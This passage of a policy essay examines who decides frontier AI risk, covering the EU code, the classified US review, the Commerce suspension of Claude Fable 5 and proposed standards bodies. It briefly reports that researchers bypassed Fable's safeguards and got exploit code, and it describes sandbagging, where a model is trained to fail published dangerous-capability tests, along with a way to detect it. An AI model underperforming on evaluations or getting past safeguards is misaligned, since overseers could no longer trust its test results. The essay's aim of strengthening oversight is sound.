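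The company still sets the risk tolerance. It has to give reasons, which SaferAI found missing from most companies' frameworks, but there is no numerical limit on what it may choose. The Commission can object that a tolerance is too high, but it would then be arguing about the meaning of "acceptable" with a company that knows far more about the model.

The Act also creates a scientific panel of up to 60 experts independent of the AI companies. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert". The Commission can then demand documents, have experts evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can challenge such decisions in the EU's courts.

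This comes fairly close to what Pettit asks for. The panel can contest a company's finding, and the Commission can change the result. But the right to start the process is limited. Businesses that build products on a model may complain to the AI Office. Other people can complain to a national authority, which doesn't supervise the models, or try to interest a member of the panel.

### A voluntary review with secret rules

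President Donald Trump set up the American review in an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He told several agencies to develop classified tests of advanced hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they may help choose. Officials had considered 90 days, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

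The order does not authorise a compulsory licence. Mondaq nevertheless expects participation to be nearly compulsory in practice, since a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and scrutiny on national security grounds. The tests cover only hacking, so the order sets no threshold for biological weapons.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and briefed companies on it on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already seen a draft and sent joint comments, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish the framework. The tests and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework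 behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said that this lack of classification was no reason to broadcast the framework to everyone.

Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, but does not clearly define either phrase. It seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some smaller developers might welcome the exemption, while others fear that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved".

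Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework, in a letter released by the policy group ARI (2026). They ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might withhold some portions for national security but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies keep their lead. Stan (2026) made the same point in her title, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

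The framework was still unpublished the next day, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The group Protect Democracy sued under freedom-of-information law and obtained 132 pages of records. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who received a copy, described the framework as only "very partly" revealed.

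### The testing centre

The government already had a testing centre outside the intelligence agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit within NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Trump did not name CAISI in the order and gave Commerce only a consulting role. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work, where people can see and question it.

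CAISI would need rebuilding first. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that it had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director had left after a few days in April, and the next after a few months. The centre had stopped publishing its assessments of models, and Congress had begun asking why. The centre also had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

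Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will alter or bury its findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, and without published assessments outsiders would have trouble noticing that findings had been altered or buried.

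The administration has since added a separate AI accord with companies. On 3 December officials met six of the signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In ISO/IEC terms, an auditor that a company controls produces only a declaration, so the status of these audits depends heavily on the auditor's contract.

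### How the government shut down Fable 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed that it could stop a model without a voluntary framework. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. That Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.

The letter barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

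Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence to export something. Officials normally use these letters to stop sales to particular buyers, and Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented. The procedure involves no public notice or comments, and the government doesn't publish the letters. Bloomberg obtained this one and published it on 16 June.

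Lawyers disagreed about whether Commerce had the authority. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in specified countries, yet applied it to foreigners in general and didn't identify any military use. Fable's users also send questions and get answers without ever receiving the model, and Commerce had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the legal case at least plausible, because some answers might count as controlled technology, but criticized the lack of any standard for using the power.

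The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said this amounted to a working cyberweapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too.

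Testers can settle much of this by giving the same task to other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company did so, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost no advantage over tools they already had. But Anthropic ran these tests after the shutdown and had an interest in the result. CAISI also tested the safeguards, but the public learned of its favourable opinion from Anthropic.

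Commerce let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave several promises from Anthropic as his reasons, including one to detect and address security risks, according to a letter that Reuters saw and DW reported. A legal technology company had sued over the controls a week earlier, but the dispute with Anthropic ended in negotiation before any court ruled on the controls.

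The government may still have been right to act. If officials believed that a cyberweapon was in public hands, it was reasonable to decide quickly rather than spend months taking comments. But they didn't give Anthropic written reasons it could answer or say what evidence would change their minds. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The government was also in court with Anthropic over the company's separate dispute with the Pentagon. Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether Commerce was applying a rule or punishing Anthropic.

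Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale for rating such bypasses. It scores how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale could shorten the next dispute, but the government would still have to decide what score justifies a shutdown.

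### Two models for a regulator

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. AI companies would provide most of the money, which he thinks is necessary to attract good staff and pay for computing.

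The body would choose the tests that define a frontier model and update them perhaps every quarter. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Models below the frontier would be exempt. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown.

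Hassabis considers it a strength that his proposed body would be "technically focused". He says that technologists should not decide alone what values people want to live by, but he expects society to take up that question after it has solved the technical problems. The body would have to set pass marks before then, and whoever decides that a model passes a biological test also decides how much risk is acceptable. Hassabis doesn't say who should choose that level or whom they should consult.

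Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would assign certification to a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he wants the agency to be able to block releases from the day it begins work. Days before the Fable letter, Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by Rozenshtein that the government should be able to stop a model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

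A public agency has a better claim than an industry body to set a risk tolerance, since Congress can tell it what to aim for and question its leader. But it can still come to depend on the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because it lacked the staff and expertise. One 737 MAX crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total. An AI agency would have even more trouble hiring people who know as much as the companies' own staff.

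Australia's November 2026 plan for a statutory regulator is closer to Amodei's model than to Hassabis's. In the United States, neither man has got what he wanted. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, had already ruled out an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration.

### FINRA without the SEC

FINRA licenses brokers, writes rules for them and punishes violations. It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees, as Constellation Research explains in *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). But the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees it at nearly every step.

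FINRA generally files proposed rule changes with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and inspect its work. A broker whom FINRA has disciplined can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power unsupervised. Federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to join FINRA.

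Hassabis wanted federal oversight for his AI body too, and Fortune (2026) cites a report that the SEC would provide it. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google decided to continue anyway. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that they hoped to launch the body without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

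Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with the working title Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that ignored it. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, says that without consequences for not complying, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard" (quoted in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). He attributes the success of international bodies such as the Basel banking committee to the consequences countries and banks faced for not complying.

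The lack of an overseer matters more for setting pass marks than for designing tests or certifying auditors. A private body could design a good hacking test, and certifying auditors is ordinary work for an accreditor. But if it set a pass mark too low, nobody outside could make it change the mark. The law professor Stavros Gadinis is concerned about political control. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The Fable letter makes this a serious argument, but a body independent of the president could still depend on the companies that fund it.

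### Cohere, Nvidia and Meta object

In a blog post of 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of using safety as cover for a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs rules but complained about who writes them, who may take part and whose interests they protect.

*Allied Tube* suggests that he has a point. The steel companies also had a real safety argument, but it didn't protect them from competition law. A body that three competitors set up without official authority would be in a similar legal position, and if it coordinated a slowdown, it would be asking rivals to produce less. American courts have sometimes excused brokers' joint conduct from competition law because the SEC supervises it closely. The Standards Authority, as planned, couldn't use that defence, so federal oversight would help the companies as well as the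 public.

Hassabis's plan partly answers Gomez. It gives open-source developers a voice on the board, exempts smaller models and lets any organisation qualify as a frontier laboratory by building a good enough model. But he also expects the label to carry prestige, and a company below the frontier might lose customers without it. The body's openness would be more credible if the three founders had invited Cohere to help design it. Publishing the pass marks and letting rejected companies appeal would also help.

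Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, criticized the warnings behind the proposals, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity irresponsible and "not grounded on science". He would be right to ask for evidence, but this is a poor argument against testing for particular abilities, such as finishing a cyberattack, which testers can measure without predicting whether AI will destroy humanity. Nvidia has a commercial interest in fast development, as the three companies do in rules they can easily meet.

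In July 2025, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Most other leading developers signed, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Going beyond the Act is a reasonable objection to raise against any code that unelected experts write, and a court could decide whether it is correct in this case. The Act still applies to Meta even though it didn't sign the code. Both Meta and Nvidia later joined the White House's accord.

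People outside the United States and the EU have hardly any say in these arrangements. TechCentral, a South African publication, notes that Hassabis's plan gives African governments no voice, though the proposed body would in effect decide which models reach African users. When Commerce cut off Fable, African users had no representative to complain to.

### Who decides what

The table shows who would make each of the four decisions and who could object. "Open" means the published plans don't settle the point.

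| Arrangement | Risk tolerance | Capability threshold | Capability finding | Response | Sees the evidence | May challenge a finding | Can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Company | Company | Company, usually with outside evaluators | Company, unless the Commission intervenes | AI Office; public gets summaries | AI Office, scientific panel | Commission, then EU courts |
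| US voluntary review | Open | NSA director, in secret | NSA director | Company | Government and the developer | Open | Open |
| Export-control letter of June 2026 | Commerce | None published | Commerce | Commerce | Government; Anthropic in part | Anthropic by negotiation; others by lawsuit | Commerce or the courts |
| Hassabis's standards body | Open | The body | The body, with federal agencies | Company at first; later a model must pass | The body and agencies | Open | Federal overseer |
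| Amodei's agency | Open | Open | Outside assessors | Agency can block release | Open | Open | Open |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Open | The body | Open, perhaps certified auditors | Open | Open | Open | No government body |

The proposals contain a lot of detail about tests but almost nothing about risk tolerance. Only the EU's code requires anyone to explain a risk tolerance, and it assigns that task to the company. Under all of these arrangements, the people who would live with the danger have no formal way to challenge a finding, except perhaps in court. Some of these gaps are natural in plans that are a few months old, and the secret American framework may fill others.

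### What has to stay secret

Publishing a test for a dangerous AI ability can help attackers and make the test less reliable. Campus Technology says that detailed hacking tests could show attackers how to improve their tools. AI companies often want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities, because a model that does well needs stronger safeguards. A company could train its model to fail the published questions while leaving the ability intact.

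Keeping the test secret causes the opposite problem. The Next Web argues that classified tests, an undisclosed threshold and a 30-day preview together create a gate that companies can't publicly challenge. Outsiders can't see whether the questions are good or whether the NSA treats companies equally. Cryptographers were in the same position with the NSA's random-number generator. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking, though it would be unfair to assume bad faith this time.

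A certifier can partly protect a test by publishing a random half of it. If a model answers 30% of 200 published questions correctly but 60% of 200 secret ones, the gap is very unlikely to be chance, and the certifier should suspect that someone trained the model to fail. Hassabis suggests that his proposed body eventually write its own secret tests and retire old ones. It could publish retired hacking tests once programmers had fixed the software flaws they involve. Questions about making a pathogen would remain dangerous for much longer, so the certifier might have to publish harmless substitutes for biology tests, as Anthropic may have done with its exercise on bacteriophages.

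Most of the rest doesn't need to be secret. Knowing that society will accept one extra expected death a year, or that a miss counts as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, doesn't help a would-be poisoner. Knowing who makes the decision, how long it takes or where to appeal doesn't help either. The threshold is riskier to publish, because a company that knew the exact pass mark could aim just below it, and an estimate of which stage of an attack AI makes easier might guide an attacker. But the threshold's general meaning, such as giving a novice the help of an expert, could be public while the questions and exact scores stayed secret.

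Secrecy is therefore most necessary for the capability finding, the decision best suited to experts, and least necessary for the risk tolerance. The coalition's letter is roughly right about what should be secret and what should be public. The White House has classified material that may well need to be classified, but it has also withheld an unclassified framework.

### Reviewers, reasons, dissent and appeal

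A few outsiders could examine material that the public can't see. Since the late 1990s, British courts have used "special advocates" in cases that depend on secret intelligence. These security-cleared lawyers represent people whom the court has excluded from part of the hearing. They can see and challenge the secret evidence, but once they have seen it, they generally can't discuss it with the person they represent, who may be the only one able to explain it. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects' movements, must be told enough of the case against them to answer it.

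A certifier could adapt both ideas. To repeat the government's comparison, Anthropic would have needed to know which task Fable had performed and which other models the government had tried. The company could argue its own case in a closed hearing if some of its staff had security clearance. The public would need an advocate more than the company would, particularly one whose job was to argue that a finding was too lenient. The advocate could also compare the secret verdicts on different companies and report whether the certifier had applied the same threshold to each.

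The main weakness is that the government decides who gets clearance and could leave out its critics. Specialists in biological weapons are also few, and many know one another or have worked for the same agencies. A legislature could let someone other than the certifier choose the reviewers and ensure that some come from neighbouring fields, as Kantrowitz wanted for his judges.

Published reasons would help people who never see the evidence. The certifier could state how likely it thinks it is that the model has crossed the threshold and how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss, then describe the kind of evidence without the details. If officials had said that they put the chance of serious danger from Fable at 5% and would accept 50 false alarms to avoid one miss, readers could have asked whether they had accounted for the security staff who lost a tool for finding flaws. Vague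 reasons such as "national security concerns" would be much less useful because they could justify almost any decision.

Outsiders also need to know that nobody changed the test after seeing the result. Cryptographers have a method for this that takes little computation. Before testing starts, the certifier runs the questions and pass mark, together with some random data, through a program that produces a short code, and publishes the code. The code reveals nothing useful about the questions, but even a tiny change to the questions or pass mark would produce a different code. A cleared reviewer can later repeat the calculation to confirm that neither has changed. This would expose a certifier that secretly changed the pass mark, but it can't fix a poorly designed test.

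A certifier that publishes only its reviewers' vote can hide how worried the minority was. Suppose nine reviewers study a model, and a legislature has said that missing a crossed threshold is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The reviewers should then declare the threshold crossed if the probability that the model has crossed it is above 10%. If six reviewers put that probability at 5% and three put it at 40%, they would vote six to three against declaring it crossed. Yet their average is (6 × 5% + 3 × 40%) / 9, or about 17%, which is well above the cut-off. The certifier would do better to publish all nine probabilities, without names unless the reviewers want to give them.

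A company could exploit a record of reviewers' dissent, as tobacco firms exploited disagreement about smoking. The risk is probably worth taking, because a published range shows whether one reviewer or half the panel disagrees. Unrecorded dissent also tends to leak, usually in a form that suits whoever leaked it.

An appeal is useful only if whoever hears it can change the result, which rules out copying ANSI's appeal panels. Appeals should also be quick, because a wrongly blocked model loses value every week. A law could let the government block a model immediately, as Commerce did, but require written reasons within a few days and a hearing before an independent panel within, say, two weeks. Under that schedule, Fable would have had its hearing before the 18 days were up.

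Companies would use the right to appeal to challenge false alarms. Misses are less likely to be appealed, since the developer welcomes the verdict and the people at risk don't know about the error. The cleared advocate for the public would therefore also need the right to appeal, and enough time to use it before release. For an open-weight model, that may be the only chance, because regulators can't recall the model once people have downloaded it.
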